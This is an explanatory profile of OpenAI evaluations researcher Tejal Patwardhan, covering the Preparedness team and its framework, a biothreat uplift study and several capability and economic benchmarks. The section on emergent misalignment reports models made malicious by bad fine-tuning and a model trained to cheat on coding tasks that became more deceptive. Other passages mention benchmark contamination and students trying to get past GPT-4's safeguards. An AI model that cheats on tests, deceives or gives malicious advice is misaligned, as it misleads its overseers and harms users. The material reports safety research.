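# Tejal Patwardhan: career and research at OpenAI

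## How did Tejal Patwardhan come to OpenAI, and what did she do on its Preparedness team?

Tejal Patwardhan is a researcher at OpenAI who specialises in measuring what AI models can do. She joined in autumn 2023 as an early member of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up to find out whether its models could help cause severe harm. From July 2024 she managed much of that team's work, and by June 2026 she led the company's frontier evals team. Her publications include a January 2024 study of AI and biological threats and GDPval, which compares how well models and professionals do paid work. OpenAI relies on such tests when deciding how to release and safeguard a model, and researchers elsewhere use several of hers to compare models.

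An evaluation, or "eval", is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is an exam, in which the tester asks the model questions with known answers and counts the correct ones. Other evaluations give the model a computer and a job to finish, then check the result. Others compare how well two groups of people do a task, one with the model and one without. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. A single experiment with human volunteers is an evaluation but not a benchmark.

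When an AI model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the result is reassuring but ambiguous, a problem that ordinary exams mostly don't have. The model may lack the skill, or the tester may have asked badly, supplied too few tools or stopped too early. Aleksander Madry, the MIT professor who founded the Preparedness team, warned his staff about this. In a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he said that anyone who declares that a risk is not yet real had "better be very confident" of their grounds for saying so (Madry, 2023).

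### What the Preparedness team was for

Madry described safety work at OpenAI as a spectrum. At one end, the Safety Systems team tried to stop people from exploiting the company's products. At the other, the Superalignment team worried about AI systems that might themselves act against people. Preparedness was in between, and he summed up its concern as bad people doing bad things with AI. Safety Systems also dealt with misuse by people, and the main difference seems to be that Preparedness was to study how the opportunities for bad actors change as models improve.

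Madry gave the team the job of tracking the current level of risk, forecasting how it would develop, and working out the procedures and partnerships needed to protect against it. The scope included anything "merely catastrophic" as well as human extinction. Madry also admitted that the field did not yet have much science in it. The team's first members therefore had to invent much of their methodology.

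OpenAI has since widened the Preparedness team's work. Its job posting *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* lists monitoring and predicting the "misalignment propensities" of advanced models, meaning their tendency to act against what their developers intend. In 2023 Madry had left that concern to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024.

### How test results lead to safeguards

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written policy linking measured dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The company published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In both versions, OpenAI lists categories of severe risk, runs evaluations in each, compares the results with thresholds set in advance, and accepts certain duties if a model crosses one.

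The first version covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded models low, medium, high or critical in each category. It committed to releasing only models that graded medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to continuing development only of those that graded high or lower. Madry called such rules "safety baselines" and wanted them to apply to security too, since a model with new capabilities is more worth stealing.

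Preparedness staff shared these decisions with others at OpenAI. Madry called the team the "technical muscle" and said it would report every month to company leadership and to a Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, including product and research staff. A listener objected that a panel made up only of OpenAI employees has an obvious selection bias. Madry replied that the group existed to guide internal governance, that OpenAI was also building a community of outside testers and auditors, and that he disliked groupthink himself. This only partly answers the objection, because insiders would still weigh any evidence that outsiders supplied.

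The second version has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Persuasion is no longer a tracked category. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the first models to go through the new process, in April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed their results and, OpenAI reported, found that neither reached High in any of the three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

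In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, without a human directing it at every stage. The rating required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

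Evaluations like Patwardhan's come first in this process. If one misses a capability, the advisory group and the company's leaders will be working from a wrong grade, even if their reasoning is sound.

### From Harvard to OpenAI

Patwardhan graduated from Harvard in 2020, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, citing the technology publication The Information. Her field of study, any student research, and any jobs she held in the three years between Harvard and OpenAI are unconfirmed in public sources.

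Patwardhan arrived as the Preparedness team was forming. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, with Madry as its leader. Its early members included Patwardhan and a colleague named Kevin, probably the OpenAI researcher Kevin Liu, though public mentions from that autumn give only the first name.

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, two months before the date Obsolete gives for its start. When Madry gave his talk on 9 December, he already had staff, referred to a blog post that had gone out "a while ago", and said that the Framework, which came out later that month, was getting its finishing touches. Patwardhan therefore joined while the team was still writing the rules that its tests would serve. The team's study of biological threats, which she co-wrote, followed in January 2024.

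### July 2024: a new head, and a new manager

Madry ran the team for less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI's leadership told employees that he would move to fundamental work on reasoning, in what it called a "bigger role within the research organization". The Information first reported the move the following week. A person who had seen the internal announcement told the publication that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

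Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day in an X post quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. He wrote that Madry had a new and very important research project. Two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". Candela had come to OpenAI from LinkedIn, where he led work on the responsible use of AI, and had earlier directed the technical strategy for responsible AI at Facebook. Weng had been at OpenAI since 2018.

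Later accounts tend to name only Weng or only Candela as the team's leader. Rafieyan, in *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, named Weng, while Obsolete named Candela. Altman's post shows that both took part. Candela held the title of Head of Preparedness, as his OpenAI biography confirms.

Patwardhan would now manage much of the team's work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*. Obsolete wrote that she began managing day-to-day operations. Both paraphrase one article in The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter, so they do not corroborate each other. The claim is still plausible, because Candela and Weng were senior executives with other concerns and Patwardhan had been on the team from the start. Neither paraphrase describes her duties in any detail.

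On 22 July, less than a week after Madry's removal, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was keeping its public commitments on safety and checking its own progress. They wanted answers by 13 August. The letter cannot have prompted the move, which came first, but the press covered the two together. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still do core AI safety work (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*), but a former senior employee later told Obsolete that, for a time, he had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power.

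Other safety staff were leaving. Superalignment had lost both its leaders in May, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote as he left that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people remained of roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He had already left when he gave this estimate, and it covers a broader group than Preparedness, but other departures that year fit the decline he described. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left in August; Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October; and Weng left in November.

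When Weng left, Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems, which changed the management above Patwardhan's team. OpenAI's advertisement *Data Scientist, Preparedness* places the team within Safety Systems, by then the name of a larger division. Heidecke had joined the company in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, and he led safety systems until July 2026.

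### Spring 2025: the work spreads out

Candela also changed roles within a year. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team, because he wanted to write code again after an eleven-year break. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the new Framework and would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity". He later became the company's head of recruiting.

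The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, with one-year terms for its leaders. Several teams now handled preparedness work, covering capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. No public account makes clear how this reorganisation affected Patwardhan's job, but her later leadership of the frontier evals team suggests that she stayed on the evaluation side.

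Obsolete complained partly about secrecy. OpenAI had not publicly announced Madry's removal or Candela's exit, and the second Framework, published the same day as the newsletter's report, did not name the members of the advisory group. A former employee told the newsletter that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety and whether anyone had done it. OpenAI justified the new structure by saying that rotating leaders would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, but this did not address the lack of disclosure.

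The Financial Times had also reported a week earlier that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The spokesperson said such descriptions were not very fair and that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall about the updated Framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to an earlier promise to test versions of a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

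Adler's point seems the more serious of the two, because it concerns the ambiguity of a failed test. If a model does badly on a biology evaluation, one way to find out whether it lacks the skill is to train it for the task and test it again. Testers who skip this step learn less from a low score, however many weeks they spend testing.

### Who has led Preparedness since

OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025. Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful, Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*. On 3 February 2026, Altman announced on social media that Dylan Scandinaro had the job. Scandinaro came from an AI safety team at Anthropic, a rival developer, according to Tang in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*.

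Five months later OpenAI reorganised again. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. He wrote that coordination on safety had become harder because models were training faster and release cycles had shortened. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

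In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team*, in an update to the story. They may disagree partly about what counts as the team, since OpenAI says several groups had shared the team's work since the spring of 2025.

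## What did her tests of dangerous capabilities find?

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), one of the earliest publications from OpenAI's Preparedness team, tested whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat. Patwardhan is the first of its 13 authors. First place usually goes to the person who did most of the work, but the paper has no note explaining who did what.

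Researchers already knew that models like GPT-4 could produce dangerous biological information. Much of it is also on the internet, so that ability alone did not show that the model made anyone more dangerous. The team therefore measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other resources alone.

### The biological threat study

The team recruited 50 biology experts, all with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use the internet but no generative AI. The other half could also use GPT-4. Experts in this half had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions, while students had the standard version.

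Each participant worked alone on five written research tasks, in random order, during a supervised session of up to five hours. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each of five stages in creating a threat. They made the tasks unrelated so nobody could combine the answers into a plan.

A virologist from Gryphon scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4. Accuracy meant including the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. A second expert confirmed the scores and an automated grader checked them again. The team also timed the participants and asked them how hard they had found each task.

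With GPT-4, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. Students gained 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. The completeness gains may be partly an artefact, because models write long answers while people don't always write down everything they find. GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, speed or perceived difficulty.

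OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and considered it inconclusive. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with 25 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could detect only very large effects. The team also did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. The experiment tested whether people could find and write down information, which is not enough to make a weapon. Participants found step-by-step instructions online more easily than the team expected, which suggests that laboratory access and practical skill are bigger obstacles than finding information.

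### Did the statistics hide a real effect?

Critics objected mainly to how OpenAI had decided which results were statistically significant. If researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a single comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect, but 50 independent comparisons have a 92% chance of at least one. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI made 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks, in both experts and students), so correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.001.

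No difference passed the corrected threshold for statistical significance. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had assessed only that measure and therefore made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his criticism on that footnote. He argued that Bonferroni corrections are meant for studies in which a scientist tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, which was that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Marcus thought the company had, probably by accident, made a real effect look like noise.

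He seems right. The Bonferroni correction treats the study's central question as one of dozens, and it is especially strict when the comparisons overlap, as they do here because the same people did all five tasks. It also makes false alarms rarer by making misses more common, yet OpenAI's researchers wanted a "tripwire" for dangerous models and wrote that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. In their defence, they had listed five measures without naming accuracy as the main one, and they disclosed the result that undermined their headline conclusion.

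Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coin flips all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the tasks were not independent, since a few unusually able people in the GPT-4 group could have raised its results on every task. He also noted that on one task, four experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and one did without it. If those five people had been split between the groups at random, at least four would have landed in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

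The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 helps experts more than novices, as Marcus concluded it does, because the experts had a different model that rarely refused. About 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of expert ones, and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards.

A statistically significant result would have meant that the uplift was probably real, but not that it was dangerous. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cautioned that even "mild uplift" might overstate the findings, since nobody had tried to create anything. Marcus had already answered this kind of reassurance by arguing that only one malicious expert needs to succeed. The fairest reading is that an unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped experts a little with finding information. The experiment was too small to rule out a larger effect, so "at most"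 was the wrong phrase.

OpenAI has since raised its assessment of biological risk from its models. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk, the first of its products to get that rating. Fortune (2025) explained the rating as meaning that a product could meaningfully help novices create known threats. A year later OpenAI was also treating all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

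### SWE-bench Verified

The first Preparedness Framework also covered model autonomy. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) warned in *MLE-bench* that if AI systems could improve their own training code, AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Between August 2024 and April 2025, Patwardhan co-wrote three benchmarks of how well models do software and AI research work on their own. Developers have since replaced all the models in the launch results, so those scores don't describe current models.

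SWE-bench, which outside researchers released in 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Many of these tests were unfair. One required the fix to display a warning with exact wording that the description never mentioned. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and threw out the 68.3% that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed. The team chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark.

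In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these problems, the best result reported, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from choosing easier ones. No programmers took the test for comparison, but the reviewers estimated that a developer would need under 15 minutes to fix 196 of the problems and over an hour to fix 45. Patwardhan is 14th of 16 authors, and a note credits six others with equal contributions.

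OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were limiting progress, engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82 problems, which make up 16% of the benchmark. A model without prior knowledge of the problems would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%.

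Some models' training data contained tasks or answers from the benchmark. This is called contamination, and it inflates a model's score. OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could recite fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. Gemini could do so given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had seen the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

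The benchmark's creators had already warned in 2024 that models had probably trained on the problems, which were public. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### MLE-bench

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a problem, such as deciphering ancient scrolls. Chan and colleagues turned 75 past contests into a benchmark. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, gets the data and 24 hours on a computer with one graphics processor. It must train a model and submit that model's predictions.

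The benchmark compares each result with the human scores from the original contest and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, bronze means finishing in the top 10%. The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score at launch, 16.9%, which doubled to 34.1% with eight attempts at each contest.

Results also depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts it to keep working. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with a scaffold designed for Kaggle, but in 0.8% with a general-purpose one. A tester who used only the weaker scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

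o1-preview won seven gold medals on average, more than the five Kaggle requires for its Grandmaster title, but the comparison with humans favors the agents. They could use newer techniques than many of the original competitors had, and some of the contests had not awarded medals at all. Kaggle problems also come with clean data and a clear goal, while researchers often have to work out the goal themselves.

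Since the contests were public, the team checked whether having seen them in training had raised GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o did no better on contests whose web pages and winning solutions it seemed to know well. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions to make the contests harder to recognise, its score went from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is good evidence that familiarity with the contests didn't inflate GPT-4o's score, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of later models.

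Agents have since improved. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported medals in 43.56% of the 75 contests. *EurekAgent* (2026) reported 85.71%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second represents six medals in seven contests, all from the benchmark's easiest group, with a single run at each. Patwardhan is tenth of MLE-bench's 12 authors and is not among the seven marked as equal contributors.

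### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on work closer to real AI research. The agents had to replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, writing all the code from scratch without looking at the original authors' code. The team then ran each agent's code on a fresh computer to check that it produced the results.

An author of each paper helped write its marking scheme, and the schemes contain 8,316 requirements in total. A score is the weighted share of requirements met, so an agent could score 20% without replicating a single paper. Human marking took tens of hours per attempt, so the team used OpenAI's o3-mini model as the judge. It agreed fairly well with human markers, scoring 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

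Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the main experiment, 21.0%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early, with a message that they had finished or were stuck. When the team changed the scaffold, the software around the models, to prevent this, o1 rose to 24.4% and overtook Claude, whose score fell.

The team also recruited eight people who had or were working towards PhDs in machine learning. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because their score is the best of three attempts at each paper. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so their score does not measure what people can do unaided.

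Patwardhan is listed last of the 13 authors and is one of eight marked as equal contributors. The last author is often the senior researcher on a project, but the note does not describe her role.

In December 2025, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2-Codex for AI self-improvement still included 30 MLE-bench contests and 10 PaperBench papers. As of August 2026, OpenAI had judged that its updated GPT-5.6 models did not reach the High level in that category.

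### How bad training changes a model

Besides these benchmarks of what a model can do, Patwardhan co-wrote a June 2025 study of why a model might turn malicious. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as law, health or car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect.

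The effect also appeared when the team rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers instead of giving it examples to copy. The researchers suspected that the training was strengthening something already in the model, because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. They compared GPT-4o's activity on the same questions before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had increased most. Then they strengthened each one to see whether it caused misalignment.

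They named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include a wartime German pilot laughing about firing on a crowd. Strengthening the feature made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better. This is strong evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

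The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the health advice answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

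Training on about 120 examples of secure code largely reversed the misalignment in a model that had trained on 6,000 insecure ones, reducing its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though it was unrelated to code. Some bad behaviour remained on a wider set of tests. The researchers warned that other kinds of misalignment might be harder to undo, and noted that they had known in advance which behaviour to look for.

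Patwardhan is eighth of the nine authors and is not among the six listed as core contributors. She is tenth of 11 in the version that Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Later work supports the main finding, but the toxic persona is only part of the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that control misalignment in four other models, all with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that bad training also weakens some features, and that reactivating some of these can make a model behave well again.

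## How did she measure the economic value of AI work?

PaperBench and SWE-bench Verified measure whether a model can do technical work, but not what anyone would pay for it. In 2025 Patwardhan co-wrote two benchmarks that come closer to measuring its economic value. SWE-Lancer adds up the prices of freelance programming jobs, and GDPval compares models with professionals in 44 occupations.

### SWE-Lancer

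*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from more than 1,400 past jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Patwardhan is the third of its four authors. The jobs were worth $1 million in total, and individual jobs ranged from $50 for fixing a bug to $32,000 for building a new feature.

A model earns the price of each job it gets right, so its score is a dollar amount. One $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 bug fixes at $50 each. A model's earnings can therefore differ considerably from the share of jobs it completes.

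Most benchmarks of this kind only ask for code, but SWE-Lancer also includes management tasks, in which the model chooses between freelancers' proposals. The model gets credit for choosing the same proposal as the manager the client hired, even though that manager may not have chosen the best one. The team graded the coding jobs with end-to-end tests, which run the finished software as a user would. Experienced engineers triple-checked these tests.

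Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at launch, earning just over 40% of the money, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*. That is a little over $400,000 at the prices clients had paid people. Clients will probably stop paying $1,000 for a job if a model can do it for a few dollars.

### How GDPval works

GDPval extends the idea beyond programming. Patwardhan is the first of 19 authors, one of nine marked as equal contributors, and the contact for correspondence. Samuel Miserendino, SWE-Lancer's lead author, and Wang also worked on it. Patwardhan is still listed first in the version published at ICLR (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026).

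In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether AI models could do economically valuable work. They wanted an earlier signal than usage or economic growth. Economists often use these measures to study a new technology, but the evidence can take years or decades to arrive.

They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. In each sector they chose the five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. They used GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a government database of occupations into digital and non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital. Retail supplied only four occupations, so the total was 44. Workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

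The list of occupations includes lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and concierges. Each one has the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers. A GDPval score therefore does not estimate how much of GDP a model could produce.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. At least three reviewers checked each task.

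The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, the "gold subset", and used those 220 tasks for its launch results. Half of the gold tasks take an expert five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

To grade a model, other professionals from the same occupation compare its deliverable with the human one and rank them without knowing which is which. A comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task for each model.

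The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced the work. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The team left these clues in because removing them would have meant changing the work.

Graders also disagreed with each other. Their average agreement was 71%, on a measure that counts a win against a tie as half agreement. Two graders choosing winners by coin toss would score 50%. The team trained an automated grader that agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, five points below a human rate that was itself low. The automated grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less well with people when judging OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues offered it as a cheap approximation and still recommend human experts.

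### Why win rates differ for the same model

The win rate is the share of these blind comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work to the professional's. Some published figures also count ties, which can change the result a lot.

If a model won 40 comparisons out of 100, tied 15 and lost 45, its win rate would be 40% if ties don't count as wins and 55% if they do. A headline writer could truthfully report either that professionals beat the model more often than it beat them, or that the model did at least as well as professionals most of the time.

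In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% including ties. The paper also gives win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3, 29.1% for o4-mini and 12.5% for GPT-4o, but it defines these as wins only, so subtracting GPT-5's figure from Claude's would exaggerate the gap between them.

Claude was best at layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate and better at following instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 often left out files that their responses promised, or failed to use the data they had.

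Appearance may have strongly affected the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. It is unclear whether these figures include ties, but the contrast is large either way. Part of it may come from the tasks, since the occupations that need plain text differ from those that need slides.

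The team also asked other experts to judge how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. These experts most often found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% for catastrophic failures such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5 should have won.

### How much time and money the models save

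OpenAI said in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that leading models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that these figures covered only the model's running time and price. Someone still has to check the work and redo it if it isn't good enough.

The paper has a more realistic calculation. An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task (H) and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt (R). Suppose the model takes M minutes and wins with probability w. If the expert tries the model once and does the task from scratch whenever it loses, the average time is:

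M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times faster than working alone, rather than 100 times faster. With GPT-4o the expert would be slower, because checking takes more time than the occasional win saves. The table shows the speedup for each OpenAI model that Patwardhan and colleagues tested.

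| Model | Win rate (ties excluded) | Without checking | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The cost savings shrink in the same way. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert without counting the cost of checking its work. With checking included, it was only 1.18 times cheaper when it had one try and 1.63 times cheaper when it had repeated tries.

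Checking also limits how much a better model can help. If a person still spent 109 minutes reviewing its output, even a model that won every comparison could make the work at most about 3.7 times faster.

The calculation understates the models' value in some ways. It treats acceptable but weaker work as useless, and it assumes that people get no better at prompting or reviewing with practice. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in medicine or law could easily exceed the savings.

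### Effort, scaffolding and context

GPT-5 and o3 did better when the researchers let them reason for longer. GPT-5 also improved when they prompted it to turn its files into images and look at them. The stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

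The team also improved the scaffold, partly by having GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. As with MLE-bench, a score therefore depends on both the model and its setup. The setups differed in the launch comparison. The team ran Claude through Anthropic's app to use its file-creation tools, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

GPT-5 did worse when the team removed context from the requests. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to format the result, and GPT-5 struggled to work out the context it needed.

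The most important objection to GDPval is that its tasks explain almost everything in advance and allow one attempt, while professionals often have to find out what a client wants and revise their work after feedback. OpenAI acknowledged this, and also that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks", and planned to add more interactive tasks in later versions. The results with shorter requests suggest that the launch scores overstate how well those models would have done in an ordinary office.

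### Is GDPval near saturation?

Scores rose quickly after the launch. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% by December 2025, as Arora (2025) noted in *GDPVAL*, almost certainly with ties included. In April 2026 OpenAI published these figures, all including ties:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
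| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons. The top five models are within five points of each other, and because graders often disagree, even excellent work will sometimes lose. GDPval's comparison with professionals is close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models.

Patwardhan and her colleagues had anticipated this, writing that the benchmark had no upper limit because testers could replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has a version called GDPval-AA that ranks models using Elo, a chess rating system based on players' results against each other.

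OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores on this version but no GDPval win rate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.5 in about four out of five comparisons. So the test can still separate models, but Elo scores for models alone don't show how they compare with professionals.

A newer model does not always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean Astra loses about 56% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on each one. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* do not include a GDPval score. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GDPval-AA as an additional test outside the firm's main index.

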